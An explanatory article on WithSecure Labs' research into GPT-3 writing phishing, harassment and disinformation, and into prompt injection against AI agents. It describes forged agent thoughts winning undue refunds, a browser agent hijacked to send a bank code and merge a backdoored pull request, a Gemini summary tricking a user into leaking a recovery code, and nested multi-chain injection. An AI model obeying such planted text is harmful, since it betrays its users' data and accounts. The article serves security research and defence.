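# WithSecure Labs' research on the misuse of language models and the security of AI agents

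## WithSecure Labs and the two dangers it studied

WithSecure Labs is the research site of WithSecure, a Helsinki cybersecurity company called F-Secure until 2022. Most of its publications are about malware and break-ins, but since 2023 they have also included studies of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text, and it then continues or answers the text it receives. For example, an LLM given a wedding invitation and a request to decline it writes a polite refusal.

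In January 2023 two WithSecure researchers reported what GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI, would write for scammers, harassers and propagandists. From late 2023 a separate group, WithSecure's consultants, studied how an outsider's text can take over an AI assistant that another person is using. The two dangers involve different attackers, different victims and different places where a defender could step in, so a model that reliably refuses to write scams may still be easy to hijack.

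### One email assistant, two attackers

An assistant that runs on an LLM might read its owner's mail, draft replies and send them. For each task, the software builds a prompt, which is all the text the model receives at one time. If the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the messages, one after another.

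Suppose the owner is a fraudster who asks the assistant for a message that looks like a bank's security warning and links to a false login page. This is misuse, in which the person operating the model uses it to harm others. The assistant does what its operator wants, and the people harmed never used it. The message is phishing, which tricks people into giving up data, money or access. (The January 2023 report *Creatively malicious prompt engineering* (Patel and Sattler, 2023) defines phishing slightly more narrowly, as messages that lure a user into opening a malicious attachment or link.) If the fraudster adds the name of the recipient's manager and a project the two share, the message becomes spear phishing, which targets a specific person.

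Suppose the same assistant has an honest owner, and a stranger sends an email with a sentence in its ordinary text telling the assistant to find the latest invoice in the mailbox and forward it to the stranger. When the owner asks for a summary of the inbox, that sentence enters the prompt with the rest of the emails, and the model may follow it. If it does, the stranger receives the invoice. Security people call this data exfiltration, the transfer of private information to someone who should not have it. The owner asked for nothing unusual and may never notice the sentence.

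Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. A user can do this directly, for instance by telling a shop's chatbot that its rules about discounts no longer apply. The stranger's email is *indirect* prompt injection, because a third party plants the text in material that the model reads on its user's behalf. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and pages as other sources of such text.

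Ordinary mail software does not have this problem in the same form, because it displays messages without following instructions in them. An LLM receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and has to tell them apart by wording, position and any markers the developer has added. A developer also cannot just make the model ignore everything in a message. If the landlord writes that the inspection has moved to Thursday and the owner wants the calendar corrected, the assistant has to use that information. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026), a survey of the field, many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress this kind of information, but fail in realistic settings where the task depends on it.

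People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the assistant declines to write the bank scam, for example, the fraudster might present the request as research for a crime novel. The two can occur together, but the invoice attack needs no jailbreak. Forwarding an invoice is an acceptable thing for an email assistant to do, and no developer would train a model to refuse it. The problem is that the request came from the attacker rather than the user.

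The damage a planted instruction can do depends largely on what the assistant can do. An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a browser or a database. The email assistant is an agent if it can search the mailbox, check the calendar and send the reply by itself. Without those tools, a hijacked assistant can still give its owner a false summary, but it cannot send anything. WithSecure's *Generative AI security*, the consultants' overview of their own studies, gives an example of each kind of harm. In one, a hijacked browser agent merges malicious code into a software project. In the other, a Gemini assistant persuades its user to reveal sensitive information after a single email from the attacker.

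One common defence is a guardrail, a filter or second model that checks what goes into or comes out of an LLM. A guardrail on the email assistant might scan incoming messages for passages that read like orders to an AI and keep them out of the prompt. That scan could catch the stranger's instruction, but the instruction may look like any colleague's request for a document. To stop the fraudster, the guardrail would have to check the owner's request, or the finished scam, for a harmful purpose.

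### The researchers behind the Labs name

Petri Allas and Risto Siilasmaa founded the company in 1988 as Data Fellows. It first trained computer users and built customised databases for industrial customers, according to WithSecure's *About us*, and took up antivirus software in 1991. It later became F-Secure.

F-Secure split into two companies in 2022. The original company kept the business that serves other organisations and relaunched it as WithSecure on 22 March 2022. The consumer business went to a new company, which now has the F-Secure name, as F-Secure's *History* sets out. All the LLM studies came from WithSecure after the split.

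Two units within WithSecure did the research. WithSecure Intelligence, created in July 2022, combined threat research with machine learning to improve the company's own products. Jacob (2022), in *WithSecure™ bringing intelligence-driven protection to defenders with creation of new unit*, listed attacks on machine learning systems among the unit's initial subjects. Andrew Patel and Jason Sattler wrote the GPT-3 report under WithSecure Intelligence's name six months after its creation.

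The agent studies came from WithSecure Consulting, whose staff test clients' systems. Much of their work is penetration testing, which uses authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The consultants could also spend part of their working time on research. One of them, Donato Capitella, has since worked on agents, guardrails and attacks that pass through several LLMs in a chain. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, describes him in a speaker's biography as the lead developer of Spikee, an open-source tool for testing LLM applications.

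Both units published on the Labs site, so "WithSecure Labs found" may refer to either. Patel and Sattler studied what a model would write and how criminals might use it. The consultants took a particular application and looked for a way to break in, roughly as they do for clients.

### Reversec, and who owns what now

In January 2025 WithSecure agreed to sell the consulting business to Neqst, a Swedish firm that invests in technology companies. About 250 employees in seven countries were to move with it, according to WithSecure's stock-exchange notice, *Inside information*. The unit relaunched as Reversec on 30 April. Salmon (2025), in *Reversec launches with offensive approach to cybersecurity*, reported that its staff also came from older security firms such as MWR InfoSecurity, nSense and Inverse Path. When the sale closed on 31 May, WithSecure (2025) gave the agreed enterprise value as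 €22.5 million, with 40% of the price depending on how the business performed that year.

The agent research moved with the consultants. Capitella now works at Reversec and publishes on a separate site, Reversec Labs. Several of the earlier articles are still on WithSecure's site, and WithSecure has since promoted one of them, about a classifier that detects prompt injection, in a customer community post about new Labs research. The work therefore appears under two company names, and the older name is sometimes on pages that look recent.

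Neqst owns Reversec. Åse Holmberg Zetterlund, formerly a managing director at the consultancy Accenture, has been Reversec's chief executive since March 2026, and Tobias Edvardsson is its chairman, as Salivio (2026) reported in *Reversec names Åse Holmberg Zetterlund as Chief Executive*.

WithSecure has also changed owners. In August 2025 the private equity firm CVC and Siilasmaa, the co-founder, offered €1.70 a share for the company, or about €299 million in all, according to *CVC-led consortium announces recommended cash tender offer for WithSecure* (2025) by Roschier, the law firm that advised CVC. They bought it through a new company, Diana BidCo. In a November notice WithSecure (2025) put CVC's share of the parent company at about 73% and Siilasmaa's at about 27%. WithSecure (2026) announced that Diana BidCo owned every share by 26 March 2026 and that the Helsinki exchange ended the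 listing that day. Antti Koskela runs the company. In September 2026 it split off a business that protects users of Salesforce, the customer-management software, but the owners stayed the same. WithSecure's *Cloud Protection for Salesforce becomes an independent company* (2026) describes the remaining business as a security platform sold mainly through IT service providers and distributors.

WithSecure still publishes research on AI, but on misuse. Its recent Labs list is nearly all malware and criminal campaigns, and the AI item on it is a May 2026 investigation of a group it tracks as GREYVIBE. *GREYVIBE*, by Hassan Nejad, describes a Russian-speaking group that has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. The group ran at least six spear-phishing campaigns, posing as a Kyiv city official and an energy company, among others. It also set up fake adult-club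 websites and used invented women on Telegram to steer victims to them. Hassan Nejad found strong signs that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram for its lures, parts of its malware and the scripts it ran on victims' machines. He thinks an LLM probably helped write LegionRelay, a piece of malware with design flaws that let WithSecure watch the group's activity for months.

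The 2023 report could not offer this kind of evidence, because Patel and Sattler were demonstrating what a model could produce, while Hassan Nejad was examining what attackers had actually deployed. In its press release, WithSecure (2026) attributed LLM assistance to the whole custom malware suite, including the Android spyware FallSpy and the remote-control program PhantomRelay. Hassan Nejad's summary of AI-assisted development is a safer guide than the press release. It names LegionRelay and several scripts for loading and disguising code, but neither FallSpy nor PhantomRelay. An early variant of PhantomRelay has also turned up with apparently unrelated criminals, and Hassan Nejad does not know where it came from.

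### Commercial interests

WithSecure and Reversec have both had a commercial interest in this research, because a convincing demonstration that an email can hijack an assistant gives companies a good reason to pay for testing of their own. WithSecure's consultants offered security services for generative AI while they were publishing studies of how such systems fail, and Reversec does the same now. Singapore FinTech Festival's *Reversec*, a sponsor's entry in the company's own words, includes generative AI security among its specialised services.

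This incentive is no reason to think the demonstrations are false. An attack on a particular assistant can be tested, and the consultants released a good deal for outsiders to try, including a fine-tuned model with its training scripts and two public practice challenges, one of them a mock banking assistant. The incentive probably has more effect on which results are published. A testing firm gains little from writing up an assistant it failed to break, so a list of successful attacks is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they succeed.

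The GREYVIBE release also has a sales angle. Most of the victims it describes are Ukrainian, many of them connected with the war, but WithSecure used the case as a warning to "mid-market organisations" that may have thought they were too small to interest a state's hackers. WithSecure's products are meant for mid-market companies. The warning may be right, but it goes well beyond the victims the investigation documented.

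The 2023 report was supported by CC-DRIVER, a project on the causes of cybercrime funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme. Public money made the report less dependent on sales, but it still reflected the company's concerns. Patel and Sattler said that one purpose of generating malicious text was to build datasets for training and testing detectors, which is close to what WithSecure Intelligence existed to do. Their conclusion that language models are "potential technical drivers of cybercrime and attacks" also reflects CC-DRIVER's focus on what drives cybercrime.

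## January 2023: what GPT-3 would write for scammers and propagandists

Andrew Patel got access to GPT-3 in about October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In The CyberWire's *The next hot AI scam* (2023), a podcast interview, Patel recalled thinking that people would soon have very cheap or even free access to such models and that it was time to look at how someone might abuse them. The experiments started with phishing emails and moved on to harassment and disinformation. Patel and Sattler published them in January 2023 as a series of examples, numbered up to 36, most of which show a prompt followed by GPT-3's output.

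CC-DRIVER, the EU project that supported the work, began in May 2020 with €5 million for three years. It had 13 partners from nine countries, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the EU's record of the project. In *CC-DRIVER*, F-Secure describes itself as a key technical partner in an effort to help European police fight cybercrime.

### GPT-3 in a word processor

Patel and Sattler worked in lex.page, an online word processor with GPT-3 built in. The model's training data went up to June 2021. ChatGPT came out while they were working, and they tried it briefly but found its interface unsuitable and ran no experiments on it. They also found its safety filters much stricter than those in lex.page, so their results are a poor guide to what ChatGPT would have written at the time. Some of the press wrongly reported that WithSecure had tested ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *Malicious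 Prompt Engineering With ChatGPT* called the research "extensive and serious" but made this mistake and attributed the outputs it described to ChatGPT.

Patel and Sattler used prompt engineering, which means finding inputs that make a model produce the desired output. Sometimes a single prompt was enough. In other cases they chained prompts, including GPT-3's answer in the next one. They tidied the formatting of the responses but did not change the wording. The study covered only the writing, not forged sender addresses, malicious attachments or attack code.

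### Scams, and crowds to vouch for them

The phishing examples look like ordinary office mail. In one, the sender cites GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the reason a company has deleted some files, and asks the recipient to upload a confidential report again. The email links to a "safemail" site that the attacker owns. GPT-3 also wrote a thread of five emails based on the same story, in which colleagues confirm the deletion and announce the new site. The thread makes the link appear to be part of an old conversation. Patel and Sattler found only "Fwd:" missing from the last subject line.

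They did the same for CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a company's chief executive and asks the finance department for an urgent transfer. The thread ran to six emails, with small talk about a flight and a car to the hotel before anyone mentioned bank details. A single-email version was less convincing. In it, the supposed chief executive assures the recipient that the transaction is legitimate, which a real one probably wouldn't think to do. Patel and Sattler judged the threads extremely valuable to criminals who lack good writers. That seems right at least about the labour saved, since a fake thread is tedious to write by hand and GPT-3 produced a different one on every run.

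For the harassment tests, GPT-3 invented a victim, Kenneth White, chief executive of a non-existent company called Cognizant Robotics, and wrote five abusive posts about him, with hashtags. The request had asked for threats, and Patel and Sattler were surprised that OpenAI's filter let it through. The threats were weak, promising justice and consequences but never mentioning violence. The posts were only as long as tweets, although the request had specified long ones, and the fifth breaks off in the middle of a hashtag. An article accusing White of faking his degree and his research had an unfinished sentence and began its conclusion twice. When the prompt listed the allegations to include, GPT-3 wrote a smoother article about covered-up deaths among the company's workers, and an angry forum post on the same theme.

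People are more likely to believe a post when others reply to it approvingly, which Patel and Sattler call social validation. GPT-3 wrote an advertisement for an imaginary investment in NFTs, which are tradable digital collectibles. It added replies from invented investors, one of whom reported a 13% gain within weeks, followed by several rounds of mutual thanks. The text read like a sales pitch, although Patel and Sattler had asked for a matter-of-fact tone, but they thought it looked much like what people were already posting on Twitter. GPT-3 also wrote a promotion for the Tide Pod challenge, a craze for eating laundry detergent capsules, with cheerful replies from supposed participants.

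In a medical example from the same part of the report, GPT-3 wrote text recommending ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, over vaccination against COVID-19. GPT-3 also wrote, wrongly, that US regulators had approved the drug for that purpose, and made up a supporting quotation from the government scientist Anthony Fauci.

### Borrowed voices and opinions

GPT-3 could imitate the Scottish novelist Irvine Welsh in a story about a dash to the toilet, but it failed when asked for a story about aliens in his style. It succeeded once Patel and Sattler gave it the toilet story as an example. It used less dialect when they asked for cybersecurity predictions in the same style, which they attributed to the lack of technical vocabulary in Welsh's books.

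Patel and Sattler's more realistic test used a short exchange between two colleagues, Evan and Kel, about quarterly goals. GPT-3 wrote an email from Kel asking a third person to book a meeting through an outside link. Patel and Sattler took this as proof that a model can fake even a subtle writing style, and they worried that criminals might plant forged confessions among leaked documents. One email is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since Kel writes polite office English, which GPT-3 tended to write anyway, and nobody who knew the writer judged the result.

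Opinions in the prompt affected GPT-3's output more clearly. Patel and Sattler asked for an article about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, then repeated the request with a paragraph of opinion before it. When the paragraph described the crowd as peaceful tourists, the article cast doubt on reports of violence. The opposite opinion produced an article with the phrase "a shocking attempt at an armed insurrection". When asked about the dangers of vaccines without an opinion, GPT-3 listed side effects and defended vaccination, but when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories, it wrote an article about tracking devices in the blood.

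Patel and Sattler compared the unslanted Capitol article to a Wikipedia entry. However, the article makes the basic error of placing the protest after Congress had counted the electoral votes, when the rioters interrupted the count.

GPT-3 could also write a prompt based on an existing text. Patel and Sattler gave it a scam email in which a supposed Ukrainian refugee asks for Bitcoin, and it wrote a prompt for generating similar emails. They found one of the new emails more moving than the original. Another closely copied the original's content and voice but dropped a character from the Bitcoin address, so the scammer would probably have received no money.

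### Fake news about events GPT-3 had never heard of

Explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, more than a year after GPT-3's training data ended. So Patel and Sattler had to paste in background on the war in Ukraine, the pipelines and American naval movements in the Baltic Sea to get an article blaming US submarines. When they left out the naval material, GPT-3 placed the American ships in the Black Sea, far from the pipelines. The article generated with all the background was coherent, except for a paragraph that stopped mid-sentence.

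Patel and Sattler also asked GPT-3 for a breaking story about explosions at the White House. The idea came from a similar false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, after which the Dow Jones index fell 150 points. GPT-3 sometimes wrongly named Donald Trump and Mike Pence as president and vice president. Unless the prompt specified whom to quote, it always quoted the president, even after stating that the president's condition was unknown. Patel and Sattler concluded that GPT-3 did not understand cause and effect. The version they printed has neither mistake because they put the right names and speakers in the prompt.

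### How much the examples prove

The examples show that GPT-3 could produce such text, but they are much weaker evidence that the text would have worked. Patel and Sattler did not send it to anyone, compare it with human-written scams or test it against a detector. They also did not count failed attempts, so a reader cannot tell whether a printed email was GPT-3's first try or its fiftieth. The failure rate matters little to a fraudster who can pick the best of fifty emails, but it is important for a system that runs unattended. Patel told The CyberWire that long articles began to repeat themselves after five or six paragraphs, which made them risky to automate.

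The lack of repeated runs also weakens the report's conclusions about prompt engineering. In one pair of examples, a request about Hunter Biden's laptop produced a hedged article when it used "could" and a flat assertion that Joe Biden was unfit for office when it used "would". Patel and Sattler concluded that single words can matter a great deal. But they printed one article for each wording, and GPT-3's output varied from run to run, so chance could explain the difference.

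Patel and Sattler ended by having GPT-3 review the report three times. One review fairly criticizes the report for proposing no solutions, and another calls it "alarmingly incomplete". A third praises its "excellent job" on detection techniques and legal frameworks, though Patel and Sattler wrote nothing about legal frameworks.

WithSecure promoted the work in grander terms in its press release, *AI-generated texts could increase people's exposure to threats* (2023), which called nearly universal access to these models a turning point in human history. Computer Weekly's *Should we be worried about malicious use of AI language models?* cited posts on criminal forums as support for the research. The security company Check Point had seen people there using ChatGPT to write malware. Those posts showed that criminals were interested, but they had little bearing on the seven experiments, none of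 which involved code.

### GPT-4 and the phishing trials

Patel and Sattler predicted that adversaries would have access to GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface in two years, but GPT-4 reached outsiders far sooner. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), from that August, already compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people had written using a set of psychological rules. It was an early attempt to test whether real recipients would click, which the January report had not done. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a university's employees received emails that seemed to come from inside the institution.

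In more recent trials, the phishing emails included personal details. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, reported a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities. Their program searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email based on it, mainly using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

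| Trial | Generic phishing, clicks | Written by an LLM, clicks | Written by people, clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* | not tested separately | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% (personalised) | 54% (personalised) |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% (personalised) | 24.2% (personalised) |

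The rates are not comparable across rows because the recipients and emails were so different. The volunteers in Heiding and colleagues' study had signed up to receive what they thought was targeted marketing, and had given their affiliation and field of work. The German employees had not volunteered, but they knew a phishing exercise was coming.

Within rows, the results of the two personalised trials seem to conflict on whether models have caught up with people. The tie in Heiding and colleagues' results is weak evidence that they have, because with roughly 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. Czybik and colleagues found a clear lead for the human writer, though with only 99 delivered emails, the writer's true rate could be from about 17% to 34%. They also used smaller, locally run models, and ChatGPT built better profiles of the targets in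 a small informal trial, so a stronger model might well have narrowed the gap.

Czybik and colleagues' main finding, that LLM personalisation almost triples the click rate of generic phishing, probably overstates the effect. The personalised emails went only to employees with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees with none. Generic emails sent to small control groups of employees with public profiles had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%. Personalisation still helped, but part of the difference came from who received the emails.

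More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. Employees with the fullest public profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that this was partly because the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted from the details that would have made an email feel personal. These employees may also have been warier.

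For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and twelve of the volunteers clicked. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that such messages can get people in this group to click, but not that AI made them more effective.

### Cost, filters and detection

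Patel and Sattler expected attackers to use language models only where it was profitable. Patel told The CyberWire that a criminal imitating the delivery company DHL, for example, could simply copy a real DHL email and change the link. For personalised emails, using a language model is now more economical than writing by hand. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 emails, or roughly 30 cents for each click they obtained, while their human writer needed nearly 12 hours for 24 clicks. Someone who needs to fool one particular person still has a reason to write by hand, but a criminal who can target any employee of a large organisation has much less reason to do so. Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, although that figure comes from an economic model, not from data on actual criminals' finances.

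Patel and Sattler correctly predicted that people would run models as capable as GPT-3 on their own machines, without a provider's safety filters. Czybik and colleagues ran their whole email pipeline on downloaded models, using a single graphics processor, though they had fine-tuned one model on examples from GPT-4o. A provider cannot refuse a request or close an account when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

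The evidence on detection is more mixed. Patel and Sattler argued that spotting machine-written text would not be enough, because honest people would use the same models, so defenders would also have to work out what a message was for. *SoK* (2025), a review of the research, found LLM-written phishing harder to tell from routine email by the conventional features that filters look for.

 

The review *SoK* attributes this partly to cleaner grammar and spelling. In a study by Czybik and colleagues, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. The researchers had reused sender names, and they note that a rule based on those names would have caught far more.

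Language models may do better as detectors. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. Models did better when asked whether an email looked suspicious than when asked what the sender intended. The sample is small for a tool that would have to read all of a company's mail. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the absence of false alarms would be compatible with a tool that wrongly flags about 0.8% of legitimate emails. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models to rewrite an email until it passes, and that fraudulent and honest messages can have identical wording.

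### What scammers and propagandists went on to do

OpenAI's reports on the accounts it has banned show people doing much of what Patel and Sattler had simulated. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes operators, apparently from China, who used or tried to use models to generate anti-American content. The ten cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) include comment spam, seemingly from the Philippines, that closely resembles the fake replies in the social validation tests. In October, OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably Russian, had used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The same report covers a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors.

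That pattern continued into 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat actors typically combine models with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. The cases in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), range from romance scams to covert influence operations. GREYVIBE, the group that WithSecure later found using ChatGPT and Gemini for its lures, also fits this description.

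These reports are good evidence that people misuse OpenAI's models, but they give little indication of the effect, such as how many people, if any, a banned network persuaded. They also leave out criminals who use downloaded models, because OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service.

Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. Heiding and Lermen worked with two Reuters journalists. One of the journalists documented cases in which criminals had abducted people, held them in scam compounds in Southeast Asia and forced them to use LLMs on scam targets. Patel and Sattler had expected humans and models to keep working together, with a person choosing the prompts and shaping the results, and in the compounds that person may be a prisoner.

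## From late 2023: how outsiders' text can hijack agents and assistants

By November 2023, Donato Capitella had built a GPT-4 chatbot for a fictional online bookshop and found several ways to trick it. The chatbot could look up a customer's orders and process refunds, but the shop's policy allowed a refund only if an order had not arrived within two weeks. *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) describes how Capitella got refunds for orders that did not qualify.

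In the bookshop example, the customer is the attacker and the shop loses the money, so the prompt injection is direct, unlike in most of the consultants' later studies. It is still the easiest example for seeing how an agent works and why false text can change what it does.

### The ReAct loop and the false order dates

The chatbot was a ReAct agent, a name that combines "reasoning" and "acting". Such an agent consists of a model, some tools and an ordinary program, the executor, that connects them. A refund request goes through a loop:

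1. The executor sends the model a prompt containing the shop's rules, a list of tools and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a thought, for instance that it needs the order date, and names an action, such as looking up the order.
3. The executor finds the action in the model's output, runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt as an observation.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and writes its next thought. The loop repeats until the model has an answer for the customer.

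The model's only record of its earlier steps, including anything it looked up, is the text in the prompt, which also contains the customer's message.

Capitella used this by putting false order dates in his message, presented as though the agent had already retrieved them from the shop's system. The dates made the order look overdue. The model treated the lookup as done, applied the shop's two-week rule to the false dates and processed the refund.

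Enterprise Security Tech's *WithSecure Research Uncovers Vulnerabilities in LLM Agents* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker forges an observation and matching thoughts, and the agent acts on the false information. In the other, the attacker forges only a thought and needs no false order record, because the thought leads the model to continue as if it had already decided on the action the attacker wants. A shop that checked every date against its database would stop the false dates, but it could still be vulnerable to a forged thought that called for some other action.

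Pilkey calls the hijacked chatbot a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that uses its legitimate power on behalf of someone who lacks that power. The customer could not issue a refund, but the chatbot could, and the shop's payment system treated the chatbot as trusted.

The problem lay only partly in the model. According to a GitHub proposal to add the case to OWASP's list of LLM risks, the agent should not be able to refund an order that doesn't exist or doesn't match the records. The person who replied agreed that the case combined prompt injection with an insecurely designed tool. A refund tool that looked up the date itself would have refused the refund even if the model had been misled.

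Many agents now call tools through a structured interface, as Rashidi (2026) explains in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, so the executor no longer has to search free text for an action. This probably makes it harder for a customer's message to pass as a tool result. It protects much less against an attacker who controls what a tool returns, such as the sender of an email that the agent opens, because that text arrives as a genuine tool result.

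### A browser agent with two actions

In 2024 the consultants tested this second kind of attack on Taxy AI, an open-source Chrome extension that carries out tasks in the browser. Its developers offered it as a research preview. WithSecure Labs chose it partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in a commercial product and partly because anyone could read its code.

At each step, Taxy AI reduces the open web page to the parts that matter for interaction, such as buttons and text fields, and numbers each one. It puts this simplified page into the prompt together with the developer's instructions, the user's task and the model's earlier thoughts and actions. The model can then only click on something, type something, or declare the task finished or failed. If it chooses to click or type, the extension carries out the action, reads the page again and builds the next prompt.

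An agent can do a lot of damage just by clicking and typing in a browser logged in to someone's accounts. Anyone who can put text on a page can try to steer an agent that opens it.

In the mailbox demonstration, a user asked the agent to open and read new emails. One of them, sent by an attacker, contained instructions to find a bank code elsewhere in the mailbox and send it to the attacker, and the agent followed them. It had to leave the attacker's email to search for the code, and Taxy AI carries only thoughts and actions from one page to the next. The attack still worked because the model had copied the attacker's instructions into its thoughts.

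The other demonstration took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The user asked the agent to look through the open issues, which are reports of problems, and make recommendations. The attacker had already submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that contained a backdoor and instructions for the agent to accept the change. The attacker had also opened an issue with instructions directing the agent to the pull request. The agent merged the backdoor into the project.

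WithSecure Labs noted that neither attack was covert. A user watching the screen would probably see the agent doing things unrelated to the task, and the models were slow enough that the user would have time to stop it. The agent's thoughts were also logged, so the user could find out later what had happened.

Watching the screen is a better safeguard than reading the log, because planted text can also influence what the model writes in the log. But both depend on the user paying attention, and much of the appeal of a browser agent is that the user can do something else while it works. A user who only reads the log afterwards will be too late to stop the bank code from being stolen.

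### Gemini and the fake upgrade

An assistant that can read private messages can also leak information without sending an email or clicking anything, if its user trusts its answers. Capitella tested this in May 2024 on Gemini Advanced, the paid version of Google's assistant. Unlike the bookshop chatbot and Taxy AI, it was a finished product from a large company.

*When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, by Capitella, describes an attack that starts with an email to the victim. When the victim asks Gemini to summarise recent mail, Gemini writes the summary and then adds a message that looks like its own. The message promises a new version of Gemini and gives the victim an activation code to submit. The code is a disguised secret from another email in the mailbox, such as an account recovery code. If the victim submits it, the attacker gets the secret.

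Capitella needed the user's help because Google had blocked easier ways to steal information. One common method is to make an assistant display an image whose web address contains the stolen information. The browser requests the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server. Whenever Capitella tried to get Gemini to produce such an image, the chat ended with an error. Links with private information in the address, which would have needed just one click from the user, failed too.

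In an interview for Practical AI's *Threat modeling LLM apps*, Capitella remembered the attack a little differently, as a link that disclosed private information when the user opened it. The written account is more reliable because it specifically reports that such links failed. The difference matters because it is much easier to trick a user into clicking a link than into copying a code and submitting it.

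WithSecure reported the problem to Google on 19 May 2024. Google classified it as an abuse risk on 30 May, and said the next day that its team knew about the issue but would not fix it for the time being. Capitella was fairly understanding, since Google had already stopped the most serious leaks and he thought it was hard to prevent an assistant from showing a persuasive message.

In 2025, Marco Figueroa found a similar weakness in Gemini for Workspace, the version for organisations. An email could make Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. In Figueroa's example, the warning said the user's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call. Kovacs reported in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* that Google had seen no evidence of this method being used in real attacks. Figueroa's attack was simpler than Capitella's because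 Gemini did not have to find a secret in another email, but both put an attacker's words into an answer that the user expected to come from Google.

### Code that leaks code

An automatic route similar to the one that failed against Gemini worked a few weeks later against Rider, JetBrains' program for writing software. WithSecure Labs' *Prompt Injection in JetBrains Rider AI Assistant* describes the flaw, which Capitella found. If a developer pasted in code containing planted instructions and asked the assistant to explain it, the assistant could produce an answer that, as soon as Rider displayed it, sent the developer's own code to an attacker. WithSecure told JetBrains on 26 June 2024. JetBrains acknowledged the report the next day and confirmed on 31 July that version 2024.2.1 fixed the problem.

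The advisory rates the flaw as medium and notes that an attack requires the developer to bring untrusted code into Rider, often from a public forum. It adds that an attacker who can arrange that might do better to put an ordinary backdoor in the code, which could then run on the developer's computer or even end up in the finished product.

This argument is weaker for newer coding agents, which can open files by themselves, so an attacker no longer needs the developer to paste the valuable material into the conversation. The Hacker News (2025) listed several products in which a prompt injection could lead the agent to read a sensitive file, including Cursor, Roo Code, GitHub Copilot and JetBrains' own coding agent, Junie.

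### Four model calls in a row

In the bookshop, Capitella could see from the chatbot's reply whether an attack had worked. Many applications make this harder by passing a request through several model calls, each with its own prompt. He built an example called Workout Planner, which uses GPT-4o to write exercise plans:

- The first call rewrites the user's request to make it clearer and more detailed.
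- The second decides which part of the application should handle it.
- The third produces the plan as structured data, with numbers for the exercises, sets and repetitions.
- The fourth turns the data into a summary for the user.

Capitella shows in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* that the usual test, sending a series of hostile messages and looking at the replies, can be misleading. In one attempt, the model obeyed the hostile message in the first call and wrote malicious code. Its output was not in the format the application needed for the next call, so the application stopped with an error, and from outside the attack seemed to have failed. In another attempt, the first call dropped most of the hostile text, and the second classified the rest as an unsupported request.

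Capitella then wrote a message that contained instructions for all four calls, one inside another, which he compares to Russian dolls. Each call passed on the text meant for the next. The third call should have stopped the attack, because a plan made only of numbers can't contain a sentence. But the application accepted data with an extra field, which carried his text to the fourth call and let him control the whole summary that the user saw.

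To show how this could harm someone other than the attacker, he assumed that Workout Planner would accept a request through a link. A victim who opened the attacker's link would see a summary containing an image, and the request for that image would send the victim's name, age, height and weight to the attacker. Google had blocked the same method in Gemini.

The article has no date. It probably came out after 22 November 2024, because Capitella's slides for a talk that day, *Should you let ChatGPT control your browser?* (2024), list eight of the group's publications but not this one. WithSecure's name on the article suggests that it came out before the consultants became part of Reversec in spring 2025.

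### What an invented application can prove

Capitella built the bookshop and Workout Planner to be vulnerable. They show each step of an attack, which is hard to do with a client's private system, but they don't show how many real shops would pay the refund. Capitella says Workout Planner is representative of applications he has seen in penetration tests. He is in a good position to know, but outsiders can't check because the tests are confidential. The Gemini and Rider results are better evidence about real products, though they are also single cases, with no count of failed attempts.

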